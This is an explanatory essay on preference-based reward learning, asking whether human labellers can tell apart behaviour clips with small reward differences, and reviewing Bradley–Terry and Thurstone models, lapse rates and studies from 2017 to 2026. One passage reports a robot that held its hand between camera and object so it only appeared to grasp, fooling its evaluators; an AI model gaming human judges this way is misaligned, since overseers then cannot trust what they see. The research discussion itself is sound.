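# Whether human labellers can reliably judge small differences in reward between similar behaviour clips

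## What a clip comparison asks of a person

Preference-based reward learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, from people's choices between samples of its behaviour. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward at each step, and gradually adopts a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects more reward. A programmer usually writes the reward function by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which. A person who can't write that function can still watch two attempts at scrambling an egg and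 say which went better.

The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward predicted by a learned function, the reward model. A program cuts short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The reward model, a neural network, updates its parameters to fit the person's answers so far. In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors who compared them had a task description of one or two sentences. They averaged three to five seconds per pair and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task.

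In a clip comparison, the labeller only has to choose between two clips, without giving a score or an explanation. How hard the choice is depends on the pair. If one clip shows a simulated walker striding along and the other shows it on its back, hardly anyone will choose wrongly. People may well choose wrongly when both clips show it striding and one stride covers slightly more ground. It isn't obvious how much those mistakes matter, and that depends partly on how the method turns choices into rewards.

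### From choices to a reward function

The rewards in a clip add up to its return, and the difference between the returns of two clips is the return gap. The method assumes that the labeller, the person who chooses, prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two clips according to the reward model. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁) turns it into 1 / [1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))], an S-shaped (logistic) function of the return gap alone. At a gap of zero the probability is one half, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows. Adding the same amount to both returns changes nothing, so people's choices can fix the differences between returns but never their level.

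To fit the reward model, the computer looks for the rewards that make the labellers' actual answers as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ(1) log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ(2) log P(2 ≻ 1)]

in which the sum runs over all labelled pairs and μ records the answer. If the labeller chose clip 1, then μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. Suppose the reward model currently puts clip 1 ahead by one unit, so that P(1 ≻ 2) is about 0.73. A labeller who chooses clip 1 adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. A labeller who chooses clip 2 adds 1.31, and the fitting procedure will then shrink the gap, or reverse it if enough answers point that way.

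Labellers can usually also call a tie, if they judge the clips equally good, or skip the pair, if they cannot compare them. Christiano and colleagues record a tie by setting μ to one half for each clip, which moves the two predicted returns closer together, and they leave skipped pairs out of the data. Someone who sees no difference between two clips could honestly give either answer, but only a tie is recorded as evidence that the clips have equal reward.

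Usage of "skip" varies. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark built around simulated teachers, programs that label pairs from a known reward in place of a person. The simulated teacher declares a tie when the return gap falls below a set threshold. It skips a pair when both returns are low, on the assumption that neither clip then shows the desired behaviour. This rule does not depend on whether anyone could tell the clips apart, although the paper's discussion of its results describes it as "skipping the queries with similar behaviors".

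The benchmark also adds a rationality constant, β, which multiplies both returns in the Bradley–Terry formula. A teacher with a very large β is always right, and one with a β of zero chooses at random. Nobody knows β for real people, and the fitted rewards absorb it, so a gap of 1 in the model's units is whatever gap people judge correctly 73% of the time. The equivalent gap in game points or metres per second will differ between tasks, and presumably between people.

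### How many labels a close pair needs

If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a labeller picks the better of two clips 73% of the time when their returns differ by 1, 62% when they differ by 0.5, and 52.5%, hardly better than chance, when they differ by 0.1. One remedy is to have many people label the same pair and take the majority choice. The majority will be right 95% of the time with roughly 10 independent labels at a return gap of 1, 42 at 0.5, and 1,080 at 0.1. When the gap is small, this number is about 10.8 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed.

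Few studies come near the upper end of that range. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 people label every pair, which is unusually many for the field. By the same calculation, the majority of 50 independent votes is right 95% of the time only for gaps above about 0.46.

Carelessness slightly increases the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues assume that the person answers at random in 10% of cases, because people still make some errors even when the difference is very large. This caps accuracy at 95% on the easiest pairs. On a pair with a gap of 0.1, it lowers accuracy only from 52.5% to 52.2%, but the signal was already so weak that the majority vote now needs about 1,340 labels.

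The reward model uses one set of parameters for all clips, so a label for one pair also affects the model's estimates for many others. Together, the labels may reveal a small gap that no single label could establish, without anyone having to buy a thousand labels for that pair. This pooling works only if errors fall on both sides and cancel. The majority vote depends on the same assumption, which is the one most likely to fail.

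Suppose the true reward for a walker is speed alone, but every labeller also favours upright posture, by the equivalent of 0.3 units of reward. Clip 1 is ahead by 0.1 on speed, but the walker in clip 2 is more upright. The labellers then respond to a gap of −0.2 and choose clip 1 only 45% of the time. With 1,080 labellers, the majority picks clip 1 about once in two thousand tries, and adding more labellers makes the wrong answer more certain. If clip 1 is instead ahead by a full unit, the same bias lowers each labeller's accuracy from 73% to 67%, and the majority still picks the better clip. So a modest bias shared by all labellers can reverse the majority's choice on close pairs without changing it on easy ones.

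The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found a bias of this kind. People's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could shift those beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the wider family of methods.) Labellers who read the same instructions may well form the same beliefs, and their errors would then lean in the same direction.

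Labellers in a crowd can also have different preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested its algorithms on crowd-sourced labels and suggested that such labels may mix several preferences, which methods designed for a single annotator struggle to capture. In that case, a majority vote gives the preference of the larger group, which is not quite the same as a less noisy estimate of the reward.

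### Two accounts of failing discrimination

On the Bradley–Terry curve, accuracy falls smoothly towards one half as the reward gap shrinks, and reaches it only when the gap is zero. The psychologist Thurstone applied the same idea in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, to lifted weights, shades of grey, children's drawings and specimens of handwriting. He observed that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer, and concluded that the person's inner response to a specimen, which he called the discriminal process, fluctuates. Each specimen has a most common response, its scale value S, and a spread of responses around it, the discriminal dispersion σ. On each occasion, the observer picks the specimen that produces the higher response.

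He defined the scale so that the responses follow a normal distribution, and the law is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1, expressed in standard deviations of a normal curve. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes all dispersions equal, so the scale distance is 1.414 times x₁₂. A gap of one dispersion then yields 76% correct choices, half a dispersion 64%, and a tenth of one 53%. This curve is very nearly the same as that of the later Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic distribution instead of a normal one.

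Unlike Bradley–Terry, the full law recognises that specimens can differ in how ambiguous they are. A companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, works through a case with three specimens of increasing ambiguity. One of the two gaps between neighbours is 50% larger than the other, yet observers would notice both 71% of the time. If clips behave like handwriting, the return gap alone does not determine how hard a pair is to judge. A walker that thrashes about may need a bigger lead than one with a clean gait before people see that it is ahead.

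Thurstone originally meant his law for one observer who judges the same pair many times. He thought it could extend to a group in which each person judges a pair once, provided that the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimen. The labellers above who favour posture would not split the group, but the extension fails for them too.

Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. In Thurstone's view, it is a by-product of inconsistent judgement, with no sharp cutoff. A rival view holds that people cannot perceive differences below a certain size and can only guess if forced to choose. Experimenters typically set the just-noticeable difference at the point where people are right 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1 on the Bradley–Terry curve, though the curve does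 not change abruptly there.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave the threshold a mathematical form in which indifference need not be transitive. Someone can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefer A to C. Economists had generally assumed this could not happen. Luce's counterexample was a row of 401 cups of coffee, each with very slightly more sugar than the last. A drinker who likes one cube of sugar and dislikes five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

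Such a drinker's ranking is called a semiorder. In the simplest form, every item has a score, and the person prefers x to y exactly when x's score exceeds y's by more than a fixed margin. Within that margin, the person is indifferent. Luce's more general version lets the margin, or just-noticeable difference, vary with the level of utility.

Suppose a labeller calls two clips a tie when their returns differ by less than 1. Given three clips with returns of 10, 10.6 and 11.2, the labeller ties the middle clip with each of the others but prefers the highest to the lowest. So ties in the data do not mean that the returns are equal, even if the labeller is honest and consistent. These ties need not do much harm. Fitted to just those three answers, the Bradley–Terry model still puts the clips in the right order, with neighbours about three quarters of a unit apart, because the labeller preferred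 the highest clip to the lowest.

Whether accuracy declines gradually or drops to chance below a threshold matters in practice. If it declines gradually, each label on a close pair carries a little information, and enough labels will identify the better clip, leaving shared bias aside. If there is a threshold, labels on pairs below it are random, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Researchers have built both assumptions into their simulated teachers. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold. Its simulated teacher labels a pair at random whenever the returns of the trajectories the two clips come from differ by less than a set fraction, between 10% and 30%, of the agent's recent average return. The range of differences that get random labels therefore widens as the agent improves. This resembles Weber's law in psychology, under which the smallest noticeable change grows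 in proportion to the stimulus.

Deciding between the two pictures by experiment takes many labels. Telling 52.5% from 50% requires over a thousand answers at the same small gap, so a study with a few dozen cannot do it. The truth may also lie between the two. Thurstone assumed that every difference in response, however slight, leads to the corresponding judgement, but he conceded that this was "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences and that isolating the effect would take refined experiments.

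### Three kinds of similarity

Papers often attribute labelling errors to clips being "similar", which can mean at least three things: the two clips are close in return, they look alike, or both come close to the behaviour the task requires. These conditions often occur together, especially late in training, when a competent agent produces many clips of much the same gait, but a pair of clips can meet one condition without meeting all three.

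Two clips can have similar returns but look very different. Many Atari games award points only occasionally, and Christiano and colleagues remark that it is relatively common for two clips both to earn zero. In such a pair, the player's ship might drift along the edge of the screen in one clip and sit in the middle firing at nothing in the other. Neither clip shows good play.

Two clips can look alike and still differ greatly in reward. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of two clips with a small but important difference, a barely visible football that a labeller could easily overlook. If the task involves the ball, one clip may be worth far more than the other, even when neither comes close to success.

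Two clips can both be close to the target behaviour and still differ clearly. For example, two robot arms might each place a block on a tower, one reaching in from the left and the other from the right. Both movements are almost perfect, but one block stays on and the other slides off in the last frame. Only the arm whose block stays on earns the reward, so the return gap is as large as the task allows, and anyone can see that the clips differ. Metcalf and colleagues mean closeness to the target when they argue that labelling gets harder for people as the agent improves.

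Clips with similar returns can show different behaviour, as the two Atari clips do. Mu and colleagues, however, argue that a popular way of choosing pairs favours clips with similar returns, and assume that such clips show "similar and often indistinguishable behaviors". Li and colleagues are more careful to separate the two conditions. They simulate one teacher whose errors become more likely as the distance between two trajectories shrinks, and another who makes errors on the pairs with the closest returns. But the returns they use are the reward model's predictions, which may be far from the true returns early in training.

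Clips that look alike and clips that are nearly equal in reward are hard to compare for different reasons, so they need different remedies. If two clips look alike but one is much better, the labeller has trouble seeing the difference, and slower playback or a hint about where to look might solve the problem. Slower playback doesn't help when the clips look different but are nearly equal in reward, because the labeller can already see the differences and has to weigh, for example, a longer stride against a wobble. It is not clear that errors on these pairs matter much, although close pairs may be among the more informative ones to ask about.

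### What "correct" means

People invented preference-based reward learning for situations where nobody has a reward function, so nobody can mark a labeller's answer right or wrong. Lee and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, where researchers have no access to the reward function in a person's head. Experimenters therefore use tasks that already have a hand-written reward, such as Atari games with their scores, or simulated walkers and robot arms. They hide this ground-truth reward from the learner and keep it as an answer key. A label is correct if the chosen clip has the higher return under the key, and the match rate is the share of human labels that are correct.

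A label therefore counts as correct if it agrees with a formula the labeller has never seen. The formulas for the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues combine distances, positions and velocities. The labeller has a second or two of video and an instruction, which for one running task in the experiments of Mu and colleagues is to run as fast as possible. The clip that better fits the instruction will nearly always have the higher reward when the gap is wide, but it may not when the gap is small. A "wrong" label on a close pair may therefore reflect a sensible reading of the instruction. Some researchers go further and deny that people judge clips by their return, or that they should.

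Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that research in this area often uses synthetic feedback computed from ground-truth rewards instead of human judgements, because user studies are costly and complicated. The practice continues in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, whose main experiments rely entirely on an oracle that always prefers the clip with the higher summed reward. Such results are informative about algorithms, but they cannot show how well people judge close pairs, because the oracle never gets one wrong.

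When labellers must pick one clip, guessing gives a match rate of 50%. A rate of 55% on close pairs therefore shows very little ability to identify the higher-return clip, and a rate clearly below 50% suggests a shared preference for the lower-return one. Pairs with exactly equal returns have no correct order, so a study has to decide whether to drop them or count a tie as the right answer. Agreement among labellers is no substitute for the match rate, because labellers who share a bias can agree on the wrong answer.

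An average match rate over easy and close pairs is misleading because it can hide poor performance on the close ones. If four pairs in five are easy, and labellers get 95% of those right but only 55% of the close ones, the overall match rate is 87%, even though they do little more than guess on the close pairs.

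## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017 and 2018

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act, often over thousands of hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could judge. Two studies by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a few hours of clip comparisons could be enough to train them. Christiano and colleagues (2017) worked with eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Neither study sorted its labels by return gap. Their main results are the trained agents' scores, which are only indirect evidence of how well people judged close pairs, but some details bear on the question more directly.

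### What the labellers had to do

In the 2017 study, robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds and Atari clips 1.7 seconds. Labellers pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". Before labelling an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. Their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or what level it had reached.

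Labellers were told to call a tie if both clips looked "about the same". That instruction is about appearance, but ties are used to train the reward model as evidence of equal reward.

For some robots, the instructions also covered close pairs. The main goal for the hopper (a one-legged robot) and the walker was to move to the right. If two clips were roughly tied on that, the labeller was to choose the one in which the robot's centre was higher. Someone who followed this rule would ignore a slight lead in distance and choose by height. If the hidden reward depended mainly on distance, many labels on close pairs would then disagree with it, even though the labeller had followed the instructions.

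To remove one source of unavoidable error, Christiano and colleagues dropped the standard robot tasks' penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Nobody can see torques in a video, so with the penalty, two clips could have looked the same but had different returns.

### Human labels against simulated ones

Each of the eight robot tasks used 700 human labels. For six tasks, the labels came from contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. One of the researchers labelled Reacher (an arm that must touch a target) and Cheetah (a two-legged runner) because time was short. Other agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher return. Depending on the task, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 to 700 simulated ones.

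The exception was the four-legged Ant, where human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first and used speed only as a tiebreaker. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it guided the agent less well. Some of the human labels that helped presumably contradicted the hidden reward, yet the agent trained on them scored higher on that reward.

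Contractors supplied 5,500 labels for each Atari game. In most games, agents trained on these labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse, and often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. In the racing game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and their agent beat one trained directly on the game's score.

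These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so "slightly worse" could be luck. Christiano and colleagues also mention possible reasons for the shortfall in Atari besides human error. Different contractors labelled the same run and may have been inconsistent with one another, and their uneven pace could have concentrated the labels on a few stretches of play.

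### Clip length and ease of judgement

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving numerical scores. They also tried clips of different lengths. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, but with longer clips, labelling time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. In the conference version of the paper, they add that going below one or two seconds saved little labelling time. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

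None of this measures labellers' accuracy, but longer clips might help with close pairs because small differences in reward add up. If one agent earns 0.01 more reward than another at every step, its lead is 0.25 after 25 steps and 1 after 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller's accuracy would rise from 56% to 73%. This assumes that the lead is steady and that people take in the whole clip, which becomes less likely as clips get longer.

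Labellers sometimes need a better view more than a longer clip. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Real and fake grasps looked alike from that angle, although only the real ones accomplished the task. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

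### A 10% chance of a random answer

Ibarz and colleagues kept the 2017 assumption that people answer 10% of pairs at random, whatever the return gap, and wrote the adjusted Bradley–Terry formula as

P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring a clip. In nine cases out of ten the person follows the curve, and in the tenth they toss a coin, which gives each clip another 0.05. The change in accuracy is small near a tie and larger at wide gaps:

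| Return gap | Accuracy, plain Bradley–Terry | Accuracy with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% |

The expected error rate rises from 0.7% to 5.6% when the reward gap is 5, but hardly changes when the gap is 0.1.

This affects how much a label that contradicts the reward model changes it. Suppose the model's predicted reward is 5 higher for clip 1 than for clip 2, and the labeller chooses clip 2. Under the plain formula, the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly fitting pushes to close that gap, is 0.99. With the adjustment it is 0.11, because the formula allows for an inattentive labeller. If the predicted difference is only 0.1, the slope falls from 0.52 to 0.47. The adjustment therefore reduces the effect of careless answers on pairs where the model predicts a large difference in reward,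 but a wrong label on a close pair counts for nearly as much as before.

Psychologists who study perception call errors of this type lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* describes them as errors that occur at a constant rate however strong the evidence is, whereas ordinary errors become rarer as the evidence gets stronger. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* estimates a lapse rate of about 10% from people who were right 95% of the time on easy two-choice trials. The rate assumed in 2017 is therefore reasonable, although recognising objects is a different task from comparing two gaits.

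A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the labeller lapsed or could not see the difference. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes estimating the lapse rate with "catch trials", which are so easy that practically every error must be a lapse. In clip comparison, a catch trial could pair a robot running with one lying on its back. If labellers got 5% of these wrong, that would support the assumption that 10% of answers are random, since about half of random answers would be right by chance.

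The adjustment does not model any special difficulty with close pairs. Predicted accuracy falls towards one half near a tie because of the plain Bradley–Terry curve, which the lapse term only flattens slightly. If people could only guess when the gap is below 1, they would be right 50% of the time at a gap of 0.5, where the adjusted formula predicts 61%. A larger lapse rate would bring the prediction closer to 50%, but it would also predict too many errors on easy pairs.

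### Mistakes in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, then improved it with clip comparisons. A full training run used 6,800 labels on clips of 1.7 seconds. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied the human labels. The program picked pairs at random, because disagreement sampling (asking about pairs on which several reward models differ most) had not worked any better. Human and simulated labels did about equally well in most games, but human labels did better only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

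Ibarz and colleagues say that random mistakes by the labellers are part of the explanation, and report that 5% to 10% of the human labels were wrong. They give no figures for individual games or return gaps and do not explain how they measured the rate. Presumably they compared each label with the game's score, the only answer key they had.

If so, the figure probably includes deliberate labels. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player explores a temple and rarely earns points, they penalised deaths, which do not affect the score. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish between mislabelling and such disagreement about what the agent should do, but a comparison with the score would count both as mistakes. The figure also depends on how they treated pairs in which neither clip earned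 any points, since the score does not rank these.

To find out how much labelling mistakes matter, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on simulated labels with several different error rates. Error rates like those of the human labellers did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. One likely reason is that when points are rare, most pairs are ties and only a few labels contain information about where the reward is, so each mistake among those few does more harm. For other tasks, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier studies in which 10% label error was enough to degrade performance significantly.

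After training, Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward models' predictions with the true scores over stretches of play. In Q\*bert, over 25 steps (the length of one clip), the predictions of the model trained on human labels didn't reflect fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while those of the model trained on simulated labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models' predictions agreed well with the score. A similar pattern appeared in Hero, another of the exploration games. The contractors may have failed to notice the second tile, or noticed it and not thought it mattered. Chance is also hard to rule out with only one human run per game. Still, this is the closest either study comes to showing that human labels lose information about small differences in reward.

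In Enduro, the reward model misjudged many pairs of similar clips, even though it was trained on perfect labels. Points accumulate continuously in proportion to the car's speed, so two very similar clips can differ by a single point, and the simulated teacher always prefers the higher-scoring one. The reward model's loss was more than four times the theoretical minimum, but the model learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent played well. Human errors on the close pairs would probably have made little difference in this game.

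### What an average mistake rate hides

Suppose the contractors got 7% of the 6,800 labels wrong, which is 476 labels. They might have made mistakes equally often on every kind of pair, whether the clips differed by a crash or by one tile. Their accuracy on the 952 closest pairs, which are 14% of the total, would then be 93%. Or they might have judged the other 5,848 pairs perfectly and guessed on those 952. Guessing would get half of them wrong, which also makes 476 mistakes, but accuracy on the closest pairs would be 50%.

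The errors could also come from a mixture of the two. If people answer 10% of pairs at random through carelessness, they get 5% of even the easiest pairs wrong. Guessing on about another 4% of pairs would bring the overall error rate to 7%. An average of 7% is therefore compatible with anything from no special trouble with close pairs to pure guesswork on one pair in seven.

The two kinds of mistake should also affect the reward model differently. If slips are uniform, 409 of the 476 wrong labels fall on the easier pairs, and some of them train the model to prefer a crash to a clean stretch of road. If people guess only on the closest pairs, the model still learns about crashes but not about fine distinctions, which is rather like what happened in Q\*bert. Ibarz and colleagues report only the rate of the mistakes they injected. If they spread these mistakes evenly over all pairs, as seems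 likely, the experiment shows how much harm careless slips do, but very little about guessing on close pairs.

More recent simulated teachers allow for both. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), for example, the noisy teacher labels nearly indistinguishable clips as equal, makes more errors as the return gap shrinks, and flips any label with a fixed probability. Real labellers also seem to find close pairs harder. When Mu and colleagues sorted human labels by return gap, the match rate fell as the gap shrank.

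## Pairs sorted by return gap: the direct measurements

Two experiments sorted pairs of clips by their true return gap and then asked people to label them. Both come from overlapping groups of researchers, mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Mu and colleagues asserted in the first version of *S-EPOA* that people often mislabel similar clips, and tested this in a later revision. For *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a second test on different tasks. Both papers are mainly about methods for choosing pairs that people can tell apart, so the researchers first had to show that some pairs are hard to distinguish.

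In both experiments, the match rate fell as the return gap shrank. The labellers in *CLARIFY* could also skip a pair, and they did so more often when the gap was small. Both papers show the rates for each gap in charts and state only the direction of the change in the text.

### Tasks and gaps

The labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips (50 time steps each) and chose the clip that better achieved the task. For *S-EPOA* they labelled 60 pairs at each return gap. For *CLARIFY* they labelled 20 pairs at each gap "across 3 random seeds", which most likely means 20 in each of three runs, or 60 per gap.

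In two of the *CLARIFY* tasks, a simulated robot arm has to turn a dial or hammer in a nail. In the third, a two-legged robot has to walk. The instructions had three steps, and labellers went on to the next step only if the clips were equal on the one before.

| Task | Return gaps | Choose first by | If equal, by | If still equal, by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | 10, 100, 300 | how accurately the arm reaches the dial | how well the gripper closes | how near the arm is to the target position |
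| Hammer | 10, 100, 300 | where the hammerhead is and whether it hits the nail properly | how well the robot holds the hammer and nail | how suitably the hammer is turned |
| Walker-walk | 1, 10, 30 | how stably the robot stands | how fast or smoothly it moves | how upright its posture is |

A gap of 10 is small on the dial task but sizeable on the walker task because their scales differ. A step earns at most 10 points in the arm tasks, which come from the Meta-World benchmark, and at most 1 in the walker task, which comes from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl). A 50-step clip can therefore earn up to 500 points with the arm and 50 with the walker. The gaps are 2%, 20% and 60% of these maximums on all three tasks.

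Equal percentages don't guarantee equal difficulty, because a gap of 2% of the maximum might be a barely visible turn of the dial on one task and a noticeable wobble on another. The experiment also has no pairs between 2% and 20%, and people's accuracy may well fall most in that range.

### Instructions that restate the reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a task description of one or two sentences. *CLARIFY* gave its labellers a ranked list of what the hidden reward measures, and each step of the instructions names the corresponding part of the reward formula, such as "the standing reward" or "the move reward".

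The *S-EPOA* instructions are looser but follow the same plan. For a running cheetah, labellers chose the faster clip or, if the speeds looked similar, the one in which the cheetah travelled further. Because both clips last equally long, distance depends only on average speed, so the second criterion adds no new information, although distance may be easier to see. For a running walker, labellers looked first at whether it stood upright, then at speed, and then at distance. For a walking quadruped, the order was upright stance, speed, and the height of the robot's centre.

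These experiments therefore partly test whether people can apply a stated rule to a video, which is a narrower skill than recognising good walking. As with the 2017 instructions for the hopper, someone who applies the rule perfectly may still disagree with the reward. The quadruped's standard DMControl reward, for example, ignores height and gives nothing extra for speed above a set target. If two quadrupeds are equally upright and both move faster than the target, a labeller following the instructions would still prefer one of them, although their returns are equal or nearly equal.

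### Errors without poor eyesight

Working down a ranked list also rules out trade-offs that a reward function allows. The reward function combines all the components into one number, so a big lead on a minor component can outweigh a small deficit on the main one.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the return is the sum of its components. Clip 1 earns 20 points for standing and 10 for moving, and clip 2 earns 19 and 14, so clip 2 has the higher return, 33 to 30. An observant labeller notices that the robot in clip 1 stands slightly better, stops at the first step, and chooses the wrong clip. A less observant labeller sees no difference in standing, goes on to the second step, and chooses correctly.

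This kind of error becomes more common as the gap shrinks. Suppose a return is the sum of two components whose differences vary independently from pair to pair, with the same standard deviation. A labeller who sees both components perfectly but always chooses by the first is right 98% of the time when the return gap is three standard deviations, 76% at one, and 53% at a tenth of one. Thurstone's curve gives the same percentages for an observer whose perception fluctuates. A match rate that falls as the gap shrinks therefore does not show that people fail to see small differences.

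Mu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations, because the simulator computes each component of the reward. They could have worked out which clip a perfect rule-follower would choose in each pair, then counted how often the labellers chose differently. Those disagreements would be failures of perception or attention, and the remaining mismatches would come from the rule.

The skipped pairs in *CLARIFY* are better evidence of real difficulty. A labeller with perfect eyesight would nearly always find some difference at the first step and would have no reason to skip. Since people skipped more when the gap was small, they must often have seen no clear difference, or none they trusted. The share of pairs answered is therefore a useful second measure, and perhaps a better measure of difficulty than accuracy.

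### Accuracy on answered pairs only

Mu and colleagues define accuracy in *CLARIFY* as agreement between human labels and the ground truth, but don't say how they count skipped pairs. It is fairly clear from another experiment in the paper that they leave them out, because accuracy was higher than the share of pairs answered. In that experiment, people labelled walker clips while a reward model was being trained on their answers. They answered 63.3% of the pairs chosen by the paper's own method, with 87.1% accuracy, and 53.3% of the pairs chosen by disagreement sampling, with 66.7% accuracy.

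Accuracy almost certainly refers to the answered pairs alone. If skips counted as wrong, accuracy could not be higher than the share of pairs answered, but it is. If skips counted as half right, someone who answered 63.3% of pairs could score at most 81.7%, which is also below the reported accuracy. If skips counted as fully right, the labellers under disagreement sampling would have got only 37.5% of their actual answers right, which is worse than guessing and hard to believe of people who knew the reward.

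Leaving out skipped pairs makes people look better at judging close pairs than they are. Suppose labellers see 60 pairs with a small gap, skip 36, and get 18 of the other 24 right. Their accuracy is 75%. If they had to answer every pair and guessed on those 36, they would get 18 more right on average, which would lower their accuracy to 60%.

The appendix to *S-EPOA* mentions no option to skip, so its labellers presumably answered every pair, even when they had to guess. If so, the two experiments' accuracy figures are not comparable, even at gaps of the same relative size.

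Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ran into the same problem with robots that plan by generating many slightly different action sequences and favouring those a learned reward model scores highly. To decide how far the robot should trust the model, they measured how often it agreed with a person on 100 pairs of these sequences. The person called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the model's agreement on the remaining, clearer pairs made it look more reliable than it was. The robot then opened a drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. After the researchers corrected for the ties, it succeeded in all 10.

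### What sixty labels can settle

If labellers get 60% of 60 pairs right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or 6.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 72%, so the result is compatible with guessing. They would need at least 39 correct answers, or 65%, to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level.

Skipped pairs make the estimate even less certain. With only 24 answers, a match rate of 75% has a standard error of nearly 9 points. If *CLARIFY* used 20 pairs per gap in total, rather than in each of the three runs, the uncertainty would be larger at every gap.

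Sixty labels at each gap are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. If accuracy is 95% at the widest gap and 60% at the narrowest, the difference is about five times its standard error. Differences between neighbouring gaps are harder to detect. A drop from 75% to 60% has a standard error of 8.4 points and could be due to chance. These calculations assume that the labels are independent, which they probably aren't, since a few people supplied all of them and may have repeated the same kind of mistake.

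The experiments therefore support a general decline in accuracy, but they cannot show whether it falls gradually or drops to chance below a threshold. Distinguishing these would take over a thousand labels at one small gap, rather than 60.

Mu and colleagues present the result as support for the simulated teacher in *CLARIFY*, which skips every pair whose return gap is below a fixed cutoff. But more skipping at small gaps is equally consistent with skipping that increases gradually as the gap shrinks.

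Neither experiment varied how alike the clips looked while holding the return gap constant. Pairs with a gap of 2% of the maximum probably include many in which the robot does almost the same thing in both clips, so people may have skipped them because the clips looked alike.

### Researchers as their own labellers

In both experiments the labellers were authors of the papers, who knew the tasks and expected close pairs to be hard. Neither appendix reports the number of labellers or whether they could tell which gap a pair came from. If they could, they might have skipped pairs with small gaps more readily. The papers share three authors, so *CLARIFY* is not an independent replication of *S-EPOA*.

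Familiarity with the reward should help a labeller, so outsiders would probably do worse than experts on pairs with wide return gaps. This is less certain for close pairs, because an outsider who forms a single overall impression might give the components weights closer to those in the reward than an expert who works down a list.

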